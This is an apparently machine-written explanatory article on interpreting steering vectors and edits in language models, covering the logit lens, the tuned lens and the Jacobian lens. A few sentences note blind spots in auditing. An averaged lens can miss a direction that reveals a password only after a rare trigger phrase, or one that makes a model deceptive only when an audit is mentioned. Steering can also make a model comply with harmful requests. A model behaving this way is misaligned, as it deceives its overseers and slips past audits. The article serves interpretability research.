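# Interpreting directions and edits in language models by their downstream effects

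## Directions, edits and two ways to interpret them

A language model turns text into long vectors of numbers, transforms those vectors layer by layer, and ends with a score for every word it might produce next. Researchers can add a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it runs, which may make its answers more cheerful or more hostile. They can also delete a component to see which ability fails, or edit the weights (the fixed numbers learned in training) to change a fact the model recalls. Any deliberate change to the weights or to the activations (the numbers computed for a particular text) is called an intervention. Interventions help control models and provide evidence about how they work, and both uses require someone to decide what the change means.

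Researchers usually name the vectors, for example "refusal" or "sycophancy". In a direction-based reading, the name comes from the vector alone, without running the rest of the model. For example, a researcher might list the vocabulary words that the vector most resembles. In an effect-based reading, the name comes from how applying the vector changes later activations or the output. The two readings often give the same name. When they differ, the cause is usually the computation that later layers perform on the vector, which a short piece of algebra isolates.

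### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector per token position, typically several thousand numbers long. This running vector is the residual stream. It starts as a stored embedding of the token, and every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the state after layer l as a plain sum:

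h_l = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_l + MLP_l)

Here h_0 is the embedding, and each layer contributes one attention output and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) output. Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several parallel attention heads. A head assigns a weight to every position up to the current one, takes a weighted average of a linear projection of the vectors there, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

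The unembedding comes after the last layer and is a matrix W_U with one row for each vocabulary token. The dot product of a token's row with the final vector is that token's score, or logit, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Since everything in the stream is a sum, researchers look for directions, which are vectors that stand for a concept or behaviour. Barez and colleagues state the linear representation hypothesis as two claims: projecting an activation onto the direction measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction shifts behaviour to match. They regard the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples. The two claims are separate, but it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

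### Making, adding and removing directions

The most common way to build a direction is difference in means. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) used it in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* for traits such as "evil" and "joy". They had a model generate 500 responses that exhibit the trait and 500 for comparison, averaged the residual stream at one layer over each set, and subtracted one average from the other to get a vector v. To steer the model, they add v back during a run, replacing the residual stream h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Any other difference between the two sets of text also ends up in v. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that steering with a "happiness" vector can make a model comply with harmful requests.

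Ablation removes a component or direction to see what depends on it. The researcher replaces its output with zero, with its average over a dataset, or with its value on another prompt. These replacements are not equivalent. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts them on a single scale, where 1 is the component's normal signal, 0 is no signal about the answer and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Zero and average ablation land at different points on that scale for different prompts, so "removing" a component may take away more or less than its whole signal.

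A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides many directions at once. It is a network trained to rebuild an activation x as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It first computes feature strengths f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ sets most entries to zero and keeps the rest positive, and then rebuilds the activation as W_dec f + b_dec. Each feature therefore has a row of the encoder matrix, which determines when the feature is active, and a column of the decoder matrix, which is what the feature contributes to the activation. Researchers add the decoder column when they steer. The SAE's construction does not guarantee that the same label fits both vectors.

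### The direct and the indirect part of an effect

Suppose a researcher adds v to the residual stream at layer l, at the last token position. Let F stand for all the computation from there to the final layer, so that the final vector is F(h). For a small v,

F(h + v) ≈ F(h) + J v

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first-order effects of a small change in h on the final vector. Multiplying by the unembedding gives the change in the output scores, W_U J v. Now, each layer adds its output to a stream that also passes straight through, so J contains the identity matrix I, which carries v to the end unaltered. Separating it out gives

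W_U J v = W_U v + W_U (J − I) v

The direct part, W_U v, involves no later layer and is the same for every prompt. The indirect part, W_U (J − I) v, is what the later layers add in response to v, and it generally varies with the prompt because J does. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) similarly splits a single layer's Jacobian into the identity and the layer's own contribution. If two later layers contribute M₁ and M₂, then J = (I + M₂)(I + M₁), so J − I = M₁ + M₂ + M₂M₁. These terms are the effects of v through the first layer alone, through the second alone, and through the first and then the second. Each further layer doubles the number of routes, counting the direct one.

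The formula leaves out the final normalisation, which rescales the stream just before the unembedding. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) holds the scale factor at its value in the ordinary run, which makes the scores linear in each layer's output. The paper also distinguishes the total effect of changing a component from its direct effect. Ablating the component measures the total effect, which is the change in the model's output when everything downstream can respond. Passing the component's output through the unembedding measures the direct effect, which is the change when everything else stays at its ordinary value. This second measurement applies only to a token at the same position, since a change can reach other positions only through attention.

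The logit lens applies W_U to an intermediate vector, which keeps only the direct part. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, keeps both parts but uses a J averaged over many contexts.

A model with two tokens and a two-dimensional residual stream shows how much the dropped term can matter. Let the unembedding rows be yes = (1, 0) and no = (0, 1), and let the steering vector be v = (3, 0.5). One later layer adds M h to the stream, with M = [[−1, 0], [1, 0]]. This cancels the first coordinate and adds its original value to the second. Then J = I + M = [[0, 0], [1, 1]], and J v = (0, 3.5).

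| Change in score | yes | no |
|---|---|---|
| Direct part, W_U v | 3 | 0.5 |
| Indirect part, W_U (J − I) v | −3 | 3 |
| Total, W_U J v | 0 | 3.5 |

Read alone, v favours "yes" by 2.5, which would multiply the odds of "yes" against "no" by about 12. Its actual effect is to favour "no" by 3.5, which multiplies the odds of "no" by about 33. Approximation error can't explain the difference, because the layer is linear and the first-order formula is therefore exact. The difference depends on where v is added. If the researcher adds the same v after the layer instead of before it, J equals I and v does produce "yes". The numbers are invented, but McGrath and colleagues describe the cancelling part of this pattern, which they call erasure, in the late MLP layers of a 7-billion-parameter model.

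In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) compare steering vectors at neighbouring layers. They used reinforcement learning to train single vectors that improve a model's performance in mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector at the last layer has no later layer to pass through, and its closest vocabulary token is "To". Appending "To" to each prompt raised the unsteered model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Interpreting the vector by its closest token was correct at this layer, as the formula requires. The vector one layer earlier acted both directly on the unembedding and through the final MLP. When they added it after the final block, leaving only the direct route, accuracy fell to roughly the level of the last-layer vector.

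On factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the very last layers had almost only direct effects. They warn that interpreting a layer by unembedding its output assumes that only the direct effect matters.

The strength of the edit also matters, because J describes only small changes. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared first-order predictions with actual steering along SAE directions in four models. The predictions were nearly exact for small steps. At a step as large as the feature's highest observed activation, they still had the right sign in nearly all cases, but at five times that size they were off by more than half for most features. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the direct part dominates as α grows without limit. The output then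 depends only on the normalised v passed through the unembedding, whatever the prompt, because normalisation inside the layers keeps their response bounded. A vocabulary reading that matches the output at very large strengths may therefore still be wrong at the strengths people use.

### What activates a direction, what it correlates with, what it causes

The question "What does this direction represent?" can be about what activates the direction, what it correlates with, or what it causes. The earlier layers determine which inputs produce a large value along the direction. The direction correlates with a concept or behaviour if that value rises and falls with it over a set of prompts. The later layers determine what the direction causes, meaning what happens when someone changes the value.

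Guo and colleagues give a small example in which an activation has two coordinates that always hold the same number X, and the output equals the second coordinate. X activates the first coordinate. The first coordinate also correlates perfectly with the output, and a linear probe (a linear model fitted to predict something from activations) gives it a slope of 1, but adding to it doesn't change the output.

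Because the coordinates move together on every natural input, observing more such inputs cannot distinguish a model that uses the first coordinate from one that uses the second. Guo and colleagues prove this more generally. When an intervention moves activations in a way that natural inputs never do, models with identical observed behaviour can respond to it in opposite ways, unless one assumes more about the models. Anyone with access to the weights can avoid this problem by computing gradients, which give the same first-order information as J, or by running the intervention.

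This gap appeared when Guo and colleagues ablated single SAE features. Among ablations that had any effect, gradient predictions matched the sign of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, against 17 to 35% for predictions from probes. The probe figures look worse than chance partly because they counted a prediction of no change as a miss, and their probe covered only the last token position, where many of the features are never active. In one example, which they picked after the main analysis, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at probability 0.349. Ablating the feature ranked first by a statistical importance score barely changed that probability, but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

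Probe accuracy can overstate or understate how much an activation affects a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found final-layer positions where a probe recovered the count accurately but replacing the activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacements flipped the answer even where probes recovered little. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for SAE features. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the model's output, whereas ablating features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's readout but not the model's behaviour.

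Knowing which words a component promotes is not enough to determine its role. Ahmad and colleagues labelled neurons by the vocabulary they promote or suppress, then tested them while models judged statements true or false. Some neurons with clear truth or falsity vocabulary had no effect on the verdict, and others pushed the model away from the correct verdict. The label doesn't show when a neuron is active, and a neuron that promotes "true" mostly on false statements would push the model towards wrong verdicts. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also describes features that change where attention heads take information from but don't match any recognisable input or output word, so they have no vocabulary label.

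Labels for SAE features commonly come from a language model that summarises the texts on which a feature is most active, so they describe what activates the feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) argues that a label meant for steering should describe outputs instead. An auditor who finds a feature labelled "deception" needs to know whether the label came from texts that activate the feature, a correlation with deceptive answers, or a test in which changing the feature changed the answers. Only the test supports a claim that suppressing the feature will make the model deceive less, but a feature that just detects deception may still be useful for flagging it.

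## Projecting a direction onto the vocabulary

A direction is a list of several thousand numbers, and nobody can tell what it stands for by reading them. The logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding to the direction, is the way to turn it into words that takes the least compute. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the lens in 2020 after noticing that decoding the intermediate states of GPT models this way often gave sensible guesses at the next word.

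### Normalise, multiply, rank

The calculation has three steps. The first is to normalise the vector. In many current models this means dividing h by its root mean square and multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain:

norm(h) = g ⊙ h / rms(h)

The second step multiplies the result by the unembedding W_U, which gives one score per token. The third step sorts the tokens by score, and the researcher reads the top ten or so. For a steering vector, the lowest-ranked tokens are also worth reading, since these are the tokens the vector suppresses.

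When the model runs, it normalises the sum h + v, never the fixed direction v alone, so projecting v by itself requires a choice about normalisation. Dividing by the root mean square scales every token's score equally and so preserves their ranking, but multiplying by the gain g can change it. Some models also add a learned offset after normalising, which would push the same tokens into every vector's list. It therefore seems best to keep the gain and drop the offset. Sinii and colleagues skip normalisation, while Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, normalises the vector as if it were an activation.

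The same projection works on a model's parameters. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites studies by Geva and colleagues and by Dar and colleagues that extended it to them from the model's states. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of the columns of its second matrix, one column per neuron. The text determines the weights in that sum, but the columns are fixed, so projecting a column shows which tokens its neuron promotes whenever it is active. An attention head needs two projections. The head's value and output matrices turn the vector at an attended position into an addition to the stream. Multiplying them by the token embeddings on one side and the unembedding on the other gives a table of which tokens the head promotes when it attends to a given token. Reading the table this way also assumes that earlier layers have left the attended vector close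 to the token's original embedding.

### The assumption that J = I

Adding a small v changes the output scores by W_U J v, while the logit lens computes W_U v. The two agree for every v only if J = I, meaning that later layers pass v along without amplifying it, rotating it or responding to it. Those layers can still write to the stream, provided they would have written the same thing without v. The condition is stricter when reading an activation, because the projection then matches the model's output only if the later layers write nothing that changes the ranking.

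For a single vector, slightly weaker conditions are enough to preserve the ranking. J v can be any positive multiple of v, or differ from v by something that raises all scores equally. Looking at v alone doesn't show whether either condition holds. The conditions hold automatically after the last layer and become less plausible the earlier the vector enters.

The assumption can fail in two ways. The model may express the same concept in different coordinates at different layers, so that v represents "Paris" well at layer 10 but doesn't resemble the unembedding row for "Paris". Or the later layers may compute something new from v, as when a vector for "France" leads to "Paris". Translating between coordinates could fix the first failure. The second is harder to fix because what the later layers compute generally depends on the rest of the prompt.

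### The logit lens as one term of an expansion

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, derive the logit lens from a Taylor series, which makes the omission explicit. A jet of order k is the Taylor polynomial of a function around a chosen base point, cut off after the k-th derivative. Write Dec for the final normalisation and unembedding together, h_l for the state after layer l and h_L for the final state. Expanding the model's output around h_l gives

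Dec(h_L) = Dec(h_l) + Dec′(h_l)(h_L − h_l) + …

The first term on the right is the logit lens, so the lens is the zeroth-order jet. The difference h_L − h_l is everything the layers after l add, and it appears only in the terms the lens omits.

Chen and colleagues also expand the layers themselves. If all L layers were linear, this would give exactly 2^L paths, since each layer doubles the number. Of these, the logit lens at layer l keeps the 2^l that use no later layer. In a 32-layer network, reading at layer 16 keeps 65,536 paths out of about 4.3 billion. The count shows how quickly the number of omitted paths grows with network depth, but not how much each path contributes, and many may contribute almost nothing.

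Real layers are nonlinear, so the paths leave a remainder. Chen and colleagues warn that this remainder may not vanish at higher orders, and that the same model has many possible expansions. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, they found that higher-order lenses gave more meaningful readings than the logit lens, perhaps because they capture indirect effects of early layers. Their first-order lens also gave scores closer to the model's real output. This second result is weaker support for the reading because the first-order term includes h_L, the state that produces the output.

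Short paths are useful because one can evaluate them on every token in the vocabulary without running any text. Chen and colleagues used the path through a single MLP to list the token pairs it promotes. In OLMo-7B, the third MLP promotes "-ing" continuations, and removing it lowered their scores, which supports the reading taken from the weights. They also compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version by adding up the weight on toxic pairs. The total was nearly the same, 0.0345 in the base model and 0.0338 in the chat version, although the score on a standard toxicity benchmark fell from 21 to 0. With the most provocative prompts, the two models were also nearly equal on a toxicity measure, at 88% and 84%. In this one pair of models, the projected weights pointed to toxicity that the benchmark did not detect.

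### The tuned lens

Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seemed to work, they thought its output hard to interpret because of representational drift, their name for the change of coordinates between layers. Their tuned lens adds a trained correction at each layer. The model's weights stay frozen. For layer l, training finds a matrix A_l and an offset b_l such that

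softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

comes as close as possible to the model's final probabilities over a large sample of text.

If a researcher adds v to h_l, the offset cancels in the comparison and the translated change is A_l v, so A_l takes the place of J in the exact formula. But J is a derivative that describes what the later layers do with a change, whereas A_l comes from a regression on ordinary text and may use anything in h_l that helps to predict the output, whether or not the later layers use it. In the earlier example, two coordinates always hold the same number and the model uses only the second. A tuned lens could put all its weight on the first and still predict the output perfectly. It would then wrongly predict that adding a vector along the first coordinate changes the answer.

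Training a translation to predict the output can also hide content. Suppose the next token is "the", and the activation also represents the city that the model will name a few words later. A translation that yields "the" does well in training whether or not its list includes the city. That is reasonable for studying how a prediction takes shape across the layers, as Belrose and colleagues set out to do, but an auditor might care more about the city.

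Nadaf's experiments give some evidence that a better fit to the final activation can make a reading worse. Nadaf trained a simplified tuned lens, with one scale and one offset per coordinate, to reproduce that activation. The lens tended to worsen the decoding of the answer more at layers where it made a larger correction (a correlation of −0.48 over 100 combinations of layer and model). Nadaf attributes this to the training, which favours large, common patterns such as syntax and position over the weak signal that carries the answer. This version can't rotate the coordinates, so it is not a fair test of the full tuned lens. The Jacobian lens, which a later section compares with both, averages J itself instead of fitting a regression.

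### A steering vector that works through its tokens

The last-layer vector from Sinii and colleagues is a good example of projection working. They trained one vector separately at each layer of a frozen model, rewarding mathematics answers that passed an automatic check. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector alone raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 14.3% to 29.4%, about half the gain from ordinary training of all the weights, which reached 43.8%.

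The vector's closest token was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. To see whether the model's behaviour matched, Sinii and colleagues compared next-token probabilities with and without the vector on 1,000 problems. The probability of "To" rose the most, as the projection predicts, but the rise was concentrated on the first token of the answer, even though they added the vector at every position. This is because, under the softmax, the effect of a score change depends on the token's starting probability. Raising one token's score by 2 takes it from a probability of 1% to about 7%, but from one in a million to only about seven in a million. "To" is a plausible first word for a solution but unlikely at most later points. So even where J = I, the token list gives only changes in score, and predicting what the model will write also requires the surrounding text.

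The list was less clear in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its first three entries were "final", "Step" and "format", with similarities of only 0.12, 0.11 and 0.09. The token whose probability rose most was "Step", not "final", and appending "Step" to each prompt improved accuracy here too. With greedy decoding, the appended word did better than the vector, plausibly because the vector also disturbs later steps.

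One layer earlier in Qwen, the vector still promoted "To", but after the opening it also promoted words about working things out, in one case "calculations" over "solution", and structural tokens such as newlines and the marker that opens a Python comment. Sinii and colleagues suggest that promoting words about working things out discourages the model from finishing too soon.

For vectors inserted at even earlier layers, they tracked the change each vector caused in the residual stream. One layer after the insertion, the change pointed in almost the same direction at every token. This agreement weakened with depth, and the change was nearly orthogonal to the vectors they had trained at later layers. By the end of the model, however, steering at any layer except the last produced similar average changes, with pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.75. Their similarity to the change from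 the last-layer vector was only about 0.21. The later layers therefore turned vectors from very different depths into similar changes, which projecting each vector separately would not have revealed.

### Rebuilding a vector from its top tokens

If a vector's top tokens captured its effect, another vector with the same top tokens should have the same effect. Todd and colleagues tested this in 2023 on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model far less capable than today's best.

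Todd and colleagues studied function vectors, which make a model carry out a task. A language model that sees several pairs such as "hot, cold" followed by a new word will usually supply the opposite, without any instruction. To find the attention heads responsible, Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers in the examples so that the pairs no longer followed a rule. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how much more probable the right answer became. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effects. Adding it at layer 9 to prompts with no examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. These figures count only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples.

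Most of the vectors projected to recognisable words. The country-capital vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", the plural vector gave "cards" and "stocks", and the antonym vector gave "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate". The English-French vector gave nonsense, although it made the model translate.

For the reconstruction, they took the 100 most probable tokens in a vector's decoded distribution and optimised a new vector to decode to the same distribution over those tokens. A second reconstruction did the same for all 50,000 or so tokens. Both matched their target distributions closely. The table gives accuracy on prompts without examples.

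| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country-capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English-French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present-past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular-plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

On four of the six tasks, the vector rebuilt from 100 tokens did about as badly as no vector. The antonym result is the most instructive. A researcher who read "counterpart" and "negate" in its token list would have named the vector correctly, yet a vector with the same list didn't produce antonyms.

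For English-French, matching every token recovered nearly the whole effect, as the last column shows. The projection did contain the information needed to reproduce this vector's effect, but it was spread over tens of thousands of small scores that people don't usually read. This makes sense because W_U has many more rows than columns, so a complete set of scores generally determines the vector's direction. The scores don't determine its length, which normalisation discards, and a wrong length could explain some of the shortfall on other tasks. For country-capital, matching more tokens gave a worse vector, but this may be partly noise, as both reconstructions varied widely between runs.

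*AlgoTrace* (2025) repeats the 100-token test on vectors for steps of reasoning and also finds that the top tokens were usually not enough to capture the effect, though for one vector they were. Nadaf built vectors by difference in means for 12 tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some steered with over 90% accuracy, but on average at most 3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct answers to any question in the task. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions rather than answers. This is partly unavoidable, because the same antonym vector has to produce "cold" from "hot" and "small" from "big", so it can't contain the particular answer. A vector could still point to the right category of word, as most of the vectors from Todd and colleagues did, but most of Nadaf's didn't.

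Running the vector through some of the later layers first can help. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) describes a decoder that passes a function vector through the next layer and the last layer before unembedding it, together with attention outputs from a blank prompt. With this decoder, the antonym vector's top five tokens included "opposite", which names the task.

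### What a token list cannot express

Models represent some things that no token could name. For instance, they keep track of position, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* mentions representations of a line's length in characters. A direction for line length might affect when the model starts a new line, but no word means "43 characters so far", so the list would at best contain a newline.

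Formatting shows up in the projection when it has its own tokens, like the newlines and comment markers in Qwen. A formatting rule is harder to spot. The capitalisation vector from Todd and colleagues projects to "Vanilla", "Copy", "Adapter", "Actor" and "Container". These words all start with a capital letter, but someone looking for a topic would probably miss that.

A more serious gap is that a token list can't show a relation, because a relation connects an input to an output and the list contains only outputs. "Moscow, Bangkok, Paris" fits a vector that makes the model talk about cities just as well as one that makes it name the capital of whichever country the prompt mentions. Only varying the prompt can distinguish the two vectors. When Todd and colleagues added the country-capital vector to a sentence about the Netherlands, GPT-J continued with Amsterdam, which is not among the vector's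 top five tokens. The same problem affects any conditional behaviour, such as a vector that makes a model deceptive only when the prompt mentions an audit.

Concepts that span several tokens are also difficult to identify this way. The unembedding has rows for the pieces of "Golden Gate Bridge" but no row for the whole phrase, and a list with "Golden" near the top could indicate many other concepts. The basic Jacobian lens has the same limitation.

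Finally, some directions, like the SAE features mentioned earlier that lack vocabulary labels, act only by changing where attention heads attend. They affect the heads through the heads' own matrices, so they need not resemble any row of W_U. An incoherent token list is therefore poor evidence that a vector does nothing. Some vectors that control whether a model refuses a request decode to nonsense.

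## Averaging a direction's effect over many contexts: the Jacobian lens

The logit lens replaces J with the identity, and the tuned lens replaces it with a regression. Computing J itself would be more direct, but J varies with the prompt, and a vector's label should hold for more than one prompt. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed averaging J over many texts and called the result the Jacobian lens. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports experiments mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

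### How to compute the lens

For each layer l, the lens has one square matrix:

J_l = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t ]

Here h_l,t is the residual stream after layer l at token position t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at position t′. The average E runs over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens that resemble pretraining text. The derivative is the earlier J, extended to include effects that attention carries to later positions. The reading of an activation h is then

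softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

and the researcher looks at the most probable tokens. Putting a steering vector v in place of h gives the tokens that v promotes on average, to first order. Each token also has its own direction at layer l, which is the matching row of W_U J_l. The dot product of this "lens vector" with h is the token's score, apart from the normalisation. Researchers can add or remove lens vectors like any other direction.

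Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, computes the matrix one row at a time. For row i, the researcher sets the gradient to 1 in coordinate i of the final vector at every position and runs one backward pass. This gives the effect of every earlier vector on coordinate i, in all layers at once. A model with 4,096 coordinates needs 4,096 backward passes per passage, which can run in batches. *REVEAL* (2026) notes that the official procedure sums over later positions instead of averaging. For passages of equal length, the sum differs from a plain average over all pairs of positions only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues differentiated the penultimate layer's output because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readings.

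Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted on ten passages instead of 1,000 still beat both other lenses, and that more passages helped only modestly. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic asked for a public review, reports in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that fitting a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model with four passages took about an hour on eight GPUs. Using a fitted lens takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* collection offers fitted lenses for open models.

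### What averaging keeps and what it removes

Suppose v represents France, and a researcher adds it in three prompts that ask, respectively, for a country's capital, language and continent. The table gives made-up changes in token scores.

| Prompt asks for | France | Paris | French | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Language | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Continent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
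| Average | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In each prompt, v has its largest effect on the answer to that prompt's question, but when the effects are averaged, the largest is on "France". Gurnee and colleagues average because the Jacobian for one prompt combines the model's general disposition to say a word with the way the concept is used in that prompt, which varies between prompts while the disposition persists.

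The same averaging removes effects that an auditor might want to find. An effect that is positive in half the contexts and equally negative in the other half averages to zero. If a direction promotes a password only after a trigger phrase, and one passage in a thousand contains the phrase, the average effect is only a thousandth as large as the effect after the phrase. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a compromise that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with separate weights. This should preserve some differences between kinds of context, but the effect of a rare trigger could still be averaged away within its cluster.

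According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian et al., 2026), the lens favours directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer, stay roughly constant across token positions, and have consistent effects across contexts. A direction without these properties may give an uninformative reading even if it matters to the model's computation.

### Effects on later tokens

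A model often retrieves information before using it. Nanda's example is the text "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model has retrieved "basketball" by the token "Jordan", although the next word is "plays". A derivative restricted to the current position measures how the activation at "Jordan" affects the prediction of "plays". The derivative of the output at "of" with respect to that same activation includes its effect on the prediction of "basketball".

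The contribution of later positions is less clear. Gurnee and colleagues tried several variants, including one restricted to the current position, and describe the results as fairly consistent. Nanda interprets the same comparison as showing that the restricted variant is only slightly better than the logit lens, and therefore that later positions account for most of the Jacobian lens's advantage.

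Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, counted the combinations of layer and position in Qwen3-8B at which a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens. Averaged over six tasks, the count was 18.7 for the full lens, 17.1 with only the current position and 15.0 with only later positions. On questions that require two facts in sequence, the count was 16.6 for the full lens, 13.3 with only the current position and 16.8 with only later ones. Later positions therefore seem to matter most when the model must combine facts, at least for Qwen3-8B. Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. Keeping only the strongest 20% of pairs raised the overall count to 22.1, so many of the remaining pairs probably add noise.

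### Finding steps that the model never writes

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, although "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, each a single-token word. The sets cover two-step facts, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming couplets and misspelt words. They chose one position per prompt in advance and counted a concept as recovered at k if it was among the top k tokens at that position in any layer. They summarised the results as the area under the recovery curve over a range of k, scaled so that always ranking the concept first gives 1.

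The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and associations and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on associations and couplets. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict the next token was unlikely to list the concept.

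Answering one two-step prompt requires identifying Mars and then its color, "red". With layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards.

A word can appear in the list without the model using the corresponding direction, so Gurnee and colleagues also removed each lens's vector for the intermediate concept from the residual stream. They measured the change in the output with KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's vector changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or tuned lens's vector.

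They then exchanged one concept for another. Let the columns of V be the lens vectors of the original concept and its replacement. The coordinates of an activation h along these two vectors are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse (the least-squares substitute for an inverse). If σ(c) is c with its two entries exchanged, the edited activation is

h + V(σ(c) − c)

For example, if an activation's coordinates are 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", the swap changes them to 0.5 and 3 and leaves the part of the activation outside the plane of the two vectors unchanged. After this swap, the model's answer to the question about legs changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, swaps produced the answer for the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In all three models, swaps succeeded substantially more often along the Jacobian lens's vectors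 than along the other lenses' vectors.

Another possible explanation is that the vector for "spider" already contains some of the vector for "8", so the swap changes the answer directly. In that case, swapping "8" for "6" should work at the same depth as swapping "spider" for "ant". Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model computes the answer from the concept.

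### Why poor next-token prediction may not be a fault

The Jacobian lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token. Through most of the network, its predictions are further from the model's output than the logit lens's. The tuned lens does best at every depth, as expected, because it is trained to match the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues call the Jacobian lens's result "a feature rather than a defect".

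They argue that the two goals conflict, as in the earlier example of a tuned lens that lists "the" and leaves out the city. When the model is about to answer "8", a lens that lists "spider" has the wrong next token but the right intermediate step. This argument is persuasive here because the recovery scores and the interventions provide separate evidence that the listed words are relevant. Without that evidence, someone could use the same argument to excuse a lens that lists irrelevant words.

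A lens can also improve its predictions without using the activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from its learned offset, which is the same for every input. The offset does not change the effect of an added vector, so in these layers the tuned lens gives almost the same result for a steering vector as the logit lens.

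### Derivatives and regression

Nanda attributes the tuned lens's weakness to its use of regression. When a model represents basketball at one layer, later layers may compute related concepts, and a regression maps basketball to all of them. A derivative instead measures the response to a tiny increase in the basketball direction. Nanda argues that this small change leaves the later nonlinear processing almost unaltered, so the reading stays closer to what the activation contains at that layer.

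A theorem that Charles Stein published in 1981 complicates this argument. Yan and colleagues use it to show that if h has a Gaussian distribution with an invertible covariance matrix, and f is a smooth function that doesn't grow too fast, then

E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The left side is the average Jacobian, and the right side is the slope of a least-squares regression. Under these conditions, the two methods give the same matrix.

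The average derivative and the regression slope can differ when the distribution is not Gaussian. For f(h) = h³, both are 3 if h is a standard normal variable. If h is always either −1 or 1, the average derivative is still 3, but the regression slope is 1, because the line through (−1, −1) and (1, 1) fits perfectly. The derivative correctly predicts the effect of a small nudge to either value, but the regression slope would better predict the effect of an edit large enough to move h from one value to the other.

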